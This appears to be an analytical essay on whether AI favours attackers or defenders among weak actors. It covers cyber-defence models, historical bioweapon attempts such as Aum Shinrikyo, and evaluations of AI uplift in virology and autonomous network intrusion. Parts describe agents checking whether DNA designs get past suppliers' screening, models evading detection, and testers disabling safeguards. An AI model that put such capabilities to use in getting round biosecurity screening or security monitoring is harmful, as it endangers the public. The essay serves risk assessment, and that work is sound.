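- Local defence superiority: a vector that the defender covers fully yields the attacker almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every vector fully.
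- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker can get through at least one vector that the defender has covered less well.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every vector, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably lacks defensive saturation, because interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, an average of one missile gets through in a salvo of ten, and ten get through in a salvo of a hundred. In that case, more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

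Software comes much closer to meeting the conditions. The number of flaws in a given program is finite, a flaw that everyone has patched is useless to an attacker, and a developer who has written one patch can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. These advantages may not hold in practice. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) points out that a patch may stop the original attack but fail against a later one, in which case the defender has not fully covered the vector. Saturation also requires defenders to patch the flaws they find. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recounts that in a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in a large body of code but patched only 61 per cent.

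Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, so applying their conditions to biology is an extrapolation. Here, each vector is a different pathogen someone might release. Local defence superiority holds where people have received an effective vaccine, but some viruses have no vaccine. Defensive saturation seems unachievable, since defenders would need to deliver a countermeasure for every plausible pathogen to whole populations. Gap exploitation is easy, because the attacker can choose a pathogen for which nobody has prepared. Aggregative success holds in an extreme form because a pathogen copies itself, whereas the harm from a software flaw is limited to what the attacker does with it. If each case infects two more people, the tenth round of infection contains about a thousand new cases for every original one.

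Several works reach a similar conclusion with different arguments. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* argues that defence in biology requires more knowledge than attack, because a medicine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe, and because the defender must prepare for every method when an attacker needs only one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. If so, giving defenders better AI than attackers would not be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the problem to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American project to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy investment.

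These arguments rest on the nature of biology rather than on measurements, and some considerations point the other way. Defenders don't have to protect everybody to stop an outbreak. If each case would otherwise infect two others, the outbreak dies out once a little over half the population is immune. Defenders could also protect against many pathogens at once if vectors are defined as routes into the body rather than as particular pathogens. Clean indoor air and good masks could cover many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has thought of, and saturation would then depend on cost.

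### Defenders who fall behind

A patch protects only the people who install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that models such as Garfinkel and Dafoe's fit a small number of "leading-edge" organisations, like large technology companies, which watch for new threats and can respond quickly. Most firms are "trailing-edge". They run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. The British government found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

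Delays in installing patches allowed two damaging attacks in 2017. The WannaCry malware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. At Equifax, an American credit agency, staff installed an urgent patch within days but missed one old application. Intruders used that application to steal the records of about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither in time.

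Murphy and Stone think that most trailing-edge firms have escaped such attacks because they were not worth an attacker's time. If breaking into a firm takes $10,000 of skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average, no profit-seeking criminal would bother. If AI cut the cost to $1,000, the firm would become an attractive target even though its defences had not changed. In the software model, this corresponds to the attacker's effort rising while the defender's stays at 5. AI may also shorten the time between the public description of a flaw and a working attack, so an update policy that was adequate a few years ago could leave a firm exposed.

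Their argument assumes that AI keeps improving and that criminals can get help from models. It also applies to some firms more than others, because a company that rents its software from a leading-edge provider gets many patches automatically. The two historical cases are imperfect evidence about weak actors, since the attackers appear to have worked for North Korea and China. WannaCry is still relevant because it relied on an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, which people could use once it was public even if they couldn't have invented it.

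Several recent models drop the assumption that the number of flaws is fixed. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), new flaws keep appearing and an organisation can repair only so many at a time. If a team repairs 20 flaws a month, an AI tool that raises the number it finds from 30 to 300 mostly produces a longer queue, and an overloaded team also becomes worse at picking out the urgent ones. Faster discovery is therefore not enough unless repair speeds up too. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a numerical example in which AI quadruples the rates of attack and of new flaws while the defence stays the same, and successful attacks more than quadruple. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the right division of a fixed defensive budget minimises the expected number of successful attacks and lets the system face a higher rate of attackers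 before that number grows without limit. The parameters in these examples are illustrative, so they show how a defence can fail but not how often real defences do.

### Layers, speed and shared warnings

So far each flaw has been a way in, but most important systems have several layers of protection, such as passwords, restricted permissions and software that looks for unusual activity. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how well such layers would hold against huge numbers of AI attackers, each trying something different. If each of n layers fails with probability p, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ, and the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

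1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ.

This is the population formula from Bostrom's argument, with each attacker's chance of success reduced by the layers of defence. In Lohn's example, ten weak layers each fail 43 per cent of the time, and the chance of a breach in five attempts is about 1 in 1,000. If the number of attempts rose a millionfold, 16 or 17 more layers would keep that chance about the same.

That result is encouraging if the concern is the number of attackers, but the same effect favours attackers if AI makes each attempt better. Raising the failure rate of each layer from 43 to 60 per cent would increase the chance of a breach in the same example from about 0.1 to 3 per cent, with no additional attempts. The result also depends on the layers failing independently, and a stolen administrator's password might open several at once.

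Lohn treats speed in a similar way. Suppose that defenders detect intruders at a rate λ and that each layer takes an attacker a time τ to overcome. The chance of passing n layers undetected is then e^(−λτn). Making both sides ten times faster leaves this chance unchanged, although faster attackers can try more often. Relative speed matters much more. With ten layers and λτ equal to 1, about 1 intrusion in 22,000 succeeds, but if attackers alone become twice as fast, about 1 in 150 does. Lohn finds it hard to predict who will gain more speed from AI. Files still take time to transfer and people still take time to open fraudulent emails, while defenders can add delays, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions.

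He also considers attackers that learn from failure, so that a layer stays broken once they get through it. With 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detection at each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is still below 5 per cent. In this case the defender has to notice the attacks and repair the damage, which trailing-edge organisations are bad at.

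The same arithmetic gives some hope in biology, because the steps in Sandberg and Nelson's chain act as layers of defence. Biology may favour attack after a release but defence before it, though AI would threaten the defender's advantage if it improved the attacker's odds at each step.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, examines what happens when attackers aim their AI at the defences themselves. In a simplified form of his model, the probability of a breach is

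q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δd)),

where q₀ is the probability before either side uses AI, d is the defender's investment in AI and δ is how effective that investment is. The attacker's AI raises h, its own power, and lowers δ. To take invented numbers, let q₀ be 10 per cent and let the defender invest until δd is 9, which cuts the chance of a breach to 1.1 per cent. If the attacker's AI then doubles h, the chance rises to 2.2 per cent. If it also halves δ, the chance rises to 3.9 per cent. Bono calls the lost effectiveness the adversarial discount. It gives the attacker more reason to invest as the defender spends more, because there is more defence to wear down.

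An organisation also has many "surfaces" to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Let M be the number of surfaces and γ, between 0 and 1, the extent to which a warning on one helps to detect attacks on the others. If the organisation has a fixed capacity to process warnings, the attacker's relative advantage at the start of the arms race is proportional to

M / (1 + γ(M − 1)).

With ten surfaces and no shared warnings, this is 10. Even a little sharing (γ = 0.1) nearly halves it, to 5.3. When γ is 1, it falls to 1, and having more surfaces is no longer a disadvantage.

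Bono extends the idea to sharing between organisations. One firm's spending on its own protection may send the attacker to another firm, whereas shared warnings protect everyone. He therefore expects firms to spend too much on private defence and contribute too little to shared detection. He says this part is economic reasoning by analogy, not derived from the model. The model also takes γ as given and ignores the cost of raising it. Redirection seems particularly relevant to an attacker who wants destruction for its own sake and does not much care who suffers it.

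### When published knowledge helps defenders

Which side benefits from a technology also depends on who can get hold of it. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat society as a whole as the defender and list six factors that affect whether an AI system favours attack or defence: its raw capability, who has access to it, how easily users can adapt it, how its developer releases it, its safeguards and the social setting. The same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. They do not weight the factors, so the list cannot be used to rank two systems, but it suggests why access and adaptability matter so much for weak actors. A state might build its own capable model, while an individual has to use one that somebody else has made available.

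Scientific publication can also favour attack over defence. Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the developer time to prepare a patch, and some AI researchers have cited this custom to defend publishing risky work. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubt that the custom suits AI. Publication helps an attacker who can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have it. It helps a defender if an effective countermeasure exists and can reach the people who need it.

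Software flaws often pass this test. Someone else will probably find the flaw anyway, a patch may take only weeks to write, and the internet can deliver it automatically. Research on making a pathogen may fail the test if the virus is hard to vaccinate against. Nuclear engineering fails more clearly, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

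They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, because much misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch. For example, people recognise colleagues by voice, and criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive. Their analysis covers only security, so publishing research that reduces security might still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

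Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. This is their answer to defenders of openness, who say that malicious actors will build their own versions regardless. Shevlane and Dafoe think that is true only of the most capable ones. States may well be above the zone, and most weak actors have been below it because they could not turn a technical paper into a working method. An AI system that helps them do so would extend the zone to less skilled actors, who could then use research already in print as well as new research.

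## Historical cases: groups and individuals who sought mass-casualty weapons

If weak actors have failed mainly because they could not turn published science into a working weapon, AI could change a great deal. The record before AI offers limited evidence on this. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known attempts by anyone outside a state programme to make and spread an airborne biological weapon: Aum Shinrikyo's in the early 1990s and the American anthrax letters of 2001.

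### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. The article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion, and a University of Pittsburgh lecture at about $1.5 billion. The cult bought a Russian military helicopter and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its money and organisation place it somewhere between a weak actor and a powerful one.

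Asahara began predicting an apocalypse in 1985. At first he said he and his followers could avert it, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary elections of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave and a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. About a dozen insiders carried out the cult's crimes, including the later attacks with chemical and biological agents. Bleek thinks each crime lowered their inhibitions and made it harder for them to leave.

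Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons, which had killed people, so for years outsiders knew little about its biological ones. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) filled much of that gap through interviews and letters with former leaders, some of them on death row. It relies heavily on what these people remembered nearly twenty years later, and it leaves several technical questions open.

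In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a powerful poison produced by a bacterium. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it brewed about 450 tonnes of liquid. Tests on mice showed no toxic effect, and a member who fell into a vat nearly drowned but did not become ill. The cult sprayed the liquid from trucks anyway, near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody noticed. In 1993 it tried anthrax, but its strain was one used in vaccines. Two members said they had planned to make the strain dangerous by genetic engineering, but Bleek thinks this was almost certainly beyond them. Neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell, and police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later.

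Any one of several problems might have been enough to make the effort fail. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Bleek argues that even with one, its members would have struggled to grow it, almost certainly exposed themselves and made few other people ill with their crude equipment. Seiichi Endo, who led the work, had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes Danzig as saying that the work required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

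Secrecy partly explains why the cult lacked a dangerous strain. It was reluctant to order bacteria from legitimate suppliers because police might have traced the purchase. It also kept the work among trusted insiders, few of whom had the necessary practical skill. The cult had millions of dollars and, as Bleek notes, was willing to spend them on these weapons, so money was not the obstacle. Its leaders made matters worse by exaggerating the progress of their projects to please Asahara.

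An AI system might have helped with some of these problems by coaching Endo in unfamiliar work and standing in for the outside experts whom the cult dared not consult. It could not have supplied a strain, and the cult might have ignored its advice, as it ignored the evidence that its test mice stayed healthy. The cult faced so many obstacles that removing one would probably not have changed the outcome.

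### Why the chemical programme did better

Aum's chemical programme had the same leader, money and motive as its biological programme, but it was more successful. Danzig attributes this to the cult's trained chemists, since a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult could also buy suitable equipment and ingredients on the open market. It built a plant to make sarin, a nerve agent, but never achieved the factory-scale production it wanted.

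In 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges hearing a case that involved the cult. The wind shifted, and the judges survived, but people in a nearby apartment building died. In March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed 20 people. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports more than 5,500 injuries in Tokyo. Transformer reports 50 severe injuries, so most of the injured were probably affected only mildly.

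In *Toxic Terror*, Tucker thinks that a conventional bomb would probably have killed more people in Tokyo. The sarin was poor and the method of release was crude. Haste may have contributed to both problems. Asahara ordered the attack only two days in advance, after learning that the police were likely to raid the cult, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Transformer suggests that the attack could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if the cult had carried out its original plan. The cult therefore mainly lacked an effective means of delivery. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory work.

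The comparison suggests that having the right specialist matters a good deal, but chemistry may also be more forgiving of mistakes than work with living organisms. The chemists' laboratory skill also didn't help the cult much with planning an attack.

Aum is also evidence against the objection that people who want to kill at random lack the patience for a long project. It kept returning to these weapons over five years, despite repeated failure. But it had a hierarchy and a shared faith to sustain it, which a lone attacker would lack.

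### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Investigators had conducted 9,100 interviews on six continents and traced the spores to a batch that Ivins had created and maintained.

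No court tested this conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him (*FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation, Harvard Poll Questions Public's Preparedness for Anthrax Attack*, Harvard National Security Journal, 2010). In 2011, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The rest of the case was circumstantial and included a chart of the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory at night.

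If investigators were right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, he had the knowledge, skill and materials that Aum lacked, but he may not have intended to kill large numbers of people. Some of the letters told their recipients to take penicillin, and investigators suspected that he wanted to revive support for his work on an anthrax vaccine. Posting a few envelopes was also a poor way to reach thousands of people, though that may have been deliberate.

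Ivins was already an expert on anthrax, so a chatbot's advice would have been of little use to him. His case is more useful as an indication of what an outsider would need. AI might teach an outsider some of what Ivins knew, but it could not provide decades of practice, a government laboratory or his flask of spores.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda began work on biological weapons in 1999 under Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. He wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. After his own failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

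Al-Qaeda first sought anthrax through a Pakistani government microbiologist, who looked for a source and equipment while attending scientific conferences in Europe. It later relied on Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a Californian university, who worked at a laboratory near Kandahar in 2001. The American invasion of Afghanistan ended the project that year. Accounts differ on how far the work had got, but there is no public proof that the group ever had a strain suitable for a mass-casualty attack.

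Al-Qaeda wanted to kill thousands of people, but biological weapons were only one of its options. Hijacked aircraft required no laboratory, and the group used them while its biological work was still at an early stage. The biological programme also had few trained staff, and al-Qaeda lost its refuge before they could make much progress.

| Case | Intent | Knowledge | Practical skill | Materials | Delivery |
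|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Strong and persistent | Some, from members' scientific training | Missing | Money and equipment, but probably no dangerous strain | Crude |
| Aum, chemical | Strong and persistent | Present | Enough for small quantities | Present | Crude and rushed |
| Anthrax letters | Present, but perhaps not for mass killing | Present | Expert | Present through the attacker's job | Reached few people |
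| Al-Qaeda, biological | Present, with other methods available | Partial | Very few trained people | Probably no suitable strain | Never attempted |

Amodei suspects that skill and the wish to kill strangers rarely occur in the same person. This table fits that suspicion fairly well, although four programmes are far too few to establish a correlation. Aum had the wish but lacked the biological skill, while the sender of the anthrax letters had the skill but apparently a more limited aim.

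### The case for tacit knowledge

Governments have had much more money and expertise than Aum, yet many of their biological weapons programmes also disappointed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied several of these programmes using archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that the work was slow and expensive and rarely produced the expected results, however much a government spent.

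Her explanation starts with living organisms, which behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them. This makes tacit knowledge more important. People learn it by working alongside someone who already has it, and a team may lose it when members leave.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives great weight to management. She argues that the organisation of work and the social environment can advance a weapons programme or hold it back, and that secrecy is particularly damaging because it stops knowledge from spreading. She finds the same constraints in large state programmes, in South Africa's smaller one and in Aum Shinrikyo. A terrorist group needs more secrecy than almost any government, so secrecy should hinder it more.

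Scholars who discussed the book in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for research on international security, called its empirical work outstanding and especially praised the interviews. However, a terrorist may need less skill than the difficulties of state programmes suggest, because armies want weapons that they can store, transport and rely on in battle, while a terrorist might accept a much cruder one.

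### Do kits and services replace skill?

The standard reply is that biology keeps getting easier. Companies sell kits that make difficult laboratory procedures routine. Others make DNA to order or carry out experiments for a fee, and machines increasingly do work that used to require manual skill. Despite Aum's failures, Danzig told Fox News that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology had increased the risk from small groups.

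Transformer gives the example of scientists who in 2017 reconstructed horsepox, a virus related to smallpox but harmless to humans, from DNA they had bought for about $100,000. The work showed that a virus can be made without an existing sample, which weakens one of the barriers that stopped Aum. But the scientists were experienced virologists, so their success is little evidence of what a novice could do with the same DNA.

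A kit requires less skill from its user because the manufacturer has already solved the hard problems. It makes commercial sense to sell kits for procedures that thousands of legitimate laboratories perform, but no company has a reason to sell one for turning a culture into a weapon. Kits therefore make some stages much easier and leave others almost unchanged. Buying a service also involves another person, who may ask what the order is for.

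AI could help with the stages for which there is no kit, because a model can respond to problems that a kit's manufacturer never foresaw. How much it helps depends on what tacit knowledge consists of. Some of it is advice that nobody has written down, which a model could pass on, but some is manual and visual skill that a person may have to acquire through practice, whatever advice is available. Researchers cannot separate the two using historical cases, so they have begun to test novices in laboratories.

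### Why attacks are rare

After the Tokyo attack, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these predictions about 25 years after Aum was active. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) recalls a similar forecast from 2008, when a US commission warned of an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred in either period. At least four explanations are possible, and they have different implications for AI.

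One explanation for the rarity of such attacks is that the work is too hard. Rosenau (2001) takes this view in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, because Aum failed despite having impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. If lack of skill has been the main obstacle, a good AI coach could make attacks much more common.

Another possible explanation is that hardly anyone wants such weapons. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," David Manheim, who runs a research organisation on catastrophic risks, told Transformer, and those who do can use guns and bombs. The behaviour of states suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) considers why states have made no major use of biological weapons since the Second World War, although several had large programmes. Besides the need for skill, it discusses a taboo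 against biological weapons and the existence of nuclear ones. Terrorists may not share these reasons for restraint, but they too can be capable of using such weapons and not want to. If lack of interest is the main explanation, AI would make less difference. However, the two explanations overlap, because some people may be uninterested only because the work is hard, and al-Zawahiri, for example, became interested when he heard that it was easy.

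Policing may also have limited the harm Aum did. Danzig and colleagues describe the Japanese police as "remarkably lax", yet their occasional actions made Aum shelve its weapons programmes several times. In 1990, for example, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its facilities because it expected a raid. Police have more chances to discover a project that takes a long time and involves many people. AI could reduce those chances by helping a smaller group finish sooner, although a company that hosts a model might notice suspicious requests and report them.

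The remaining possibility is luck. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which several empty chambers don't show that the next one is empty. If each of the two known attempts at an airborne biological attack had an even chance of killing thousands, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither did. Aum carried out many releases, but they shared the same faults, so they amount to little more than one trial. If the sender of the anthrax letters never meant to kill thousands, Aum's is the only relevant attempt.

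The count may also be incomplete. A group that gave up after a few failed experiments would have had good reason to keep quiet, and governments do not always disclose the plots they stop. If there were many such failures, attempts have been more common and less likely to succeed than the public record suggests.

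## Tests of AI systems working alone

Seiichi Endo, who led Aum's biological work, could hardly ask outside experts for advice without risking exposure. One way to estimate what a model could offer someone in his position is to test the model without a human user. Researchers give it laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of specialists. To test an agent, they give it a goal and some tools and record how much of the task it completes.

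Tests of AI systems working alone measure C_AI in the expression C_eff = f(C_user, C_AI, X). Biology tests have mostly evaluated advice, which a novice still has to understand and act on. Cyber tests mostly evaluate agents, so their results are better evidence of what a weak actor could do.

### Laboratory questions and protocols

The Virology Capabilities Test, a project led by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and lists several statements about it. Respondents get credit only if they pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent in April 2025, better than 94 per cent of the experts.

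The strict marking helps explain why the experts scored so low. A virologist who fails a question on paper might still solve the problem in the lab by repeating a step or asking a colleague. The model's score is therefore good evidence that it can give expert-level advice, but it doesn't mean the model is twice as good at virology as the experts.

Results also depend on the kind of troubleshooting tested. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores on a related set of 350 SecureBio questions, where every model beat the human experts' average of 40 per cent. OpenAI also gave the same models published laboratory protocols with serious errors added and asked how to fix them. Every model scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

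The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had a larger lead over experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results from AISI's private questions about problems in biological experiments. Experts scored 44 per cent, and the best models scored a little over 80 per cent. Models had also begun to outperform experts on questions with images, such as a photograph of a contaminated dish. This makes it easier for novices to get help, because they may not know how to describe what they see.

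AISI also asked models to write full protocols for dual-use procedures and graded them out of ten, with a score below five meaning that something essential was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the grades. The laboratory work makes this stronger evidence than a written test alone, but a beginner may still fail with a protocol that works for trained staff.

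Language models grade many of these answers because experts are slow and expensive. AISI says it is still working out how to validate such graders. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, conclude that the accuracy of their automated grader needs more rigorous study. A grader that shares a model's misconceptions could mark a confident mistake as correct.

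Of the five components of an attack, these tests cover only knowledge and the part of practical skill that someone can put into words.

### Agents in biology

AI agents can do some biological work alone because it takes place entirely on a computer. In AISI's tests, agents could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when given vague instructions. They still struggled to produce a complete design.

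SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces a more demanding test called ABC-Bench. Agents had to design DNA fragments, test whether a design could get past DNA suppliers' screening of orders, and write code for a laboratory robot. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. The agents did best where published knowledge was enough and worst where the work needed original reasoning. In three laboratory checks, a robot running a model's code assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Such a robot reduces the need for manual skill, although somebody still has to load it.

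RAND, an American research institute, has found more uneven performance. ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) summarises a RAND study of eight agents that designed DNA segments, worked with a DNA-making machine and wrote protocols. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents on specialised biological software, which usually takes expertise to run. The agents could manage the first steps, and the researchers recommend further tests of whether agents can use the software for design.

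An AI system that succeeds in "some attempts" is less useful to a novice than to an expert. An expert can look at ten designs and discard the bad ones, but a novice may learn which were bad only after weeks of failed experiments. In a cyberattack, by contrast, the result of an attempt is usually clear within seconds, and the agent can try again.

### Simulated cyberattacks

AISI's simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. In late 2023, models succeeded at fewer than 9 per cent of the tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks a year earlier.

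A real intrusion combines many such tasks, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

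AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per version are too few to rule out luck as the reason the two versions' results differed. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

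Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of completing a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need to pass each one about 96 per cent of the time to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish in 6 of 10. An attacker who made five independent attempts, each with a 3 in 10 chance of success, would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures.

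AISI also tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In May, for example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

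It is unclear how much better the two models are, because they solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what a determined user could achieve. The trend's direction is much better established than its current speed.

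"The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. AISI then built harder simulations, including "Zero Energy", a model of a research company's network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

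| Simulation | Model | Date reported | Attempts completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
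| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The models received an objective and no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that price, attacking the firm in the earlier example, which would bring a criminal $5,000, would be very profitable. But the $168 excludes the cost of getting into the network and of obtaining a model without safeguards.

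Zero Energy was still an easier target than it sounds, because it had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them login details. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get into one.

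Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points matter for the trailing-edge firms that Murphy and Stone describe, because few of them have a security team watching at night.

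Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, used real software and devices instead of a simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found several zero days, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. On a separate set of tasks about avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. Since the newer model was much better at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection, AISI's simulations, which had no active defenders, may considerably overstate what the models could do against them.

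### Skilled testers and unskilled users

Testers know how to get the most from a model. AISI spent two weeks improving the software that connected one model to its tools, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Testers also often work with the safeguards off. A novice would have to get past the safeguards and might not know what to ask for.

Test results also depend on how questions are phrased. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines conversations between novices and mid-2025 models during a laboratory trial. The models often gave wrong advice, even about a step that required no bench work, and they performed much worse on poorly written questions than 2026 models do. An expert tester could therefore have overestimated how useful the earlier models would be to a beginner. If newer models depend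 less on careful questions, the gap between the help testers get and the help novices get is shrinking.

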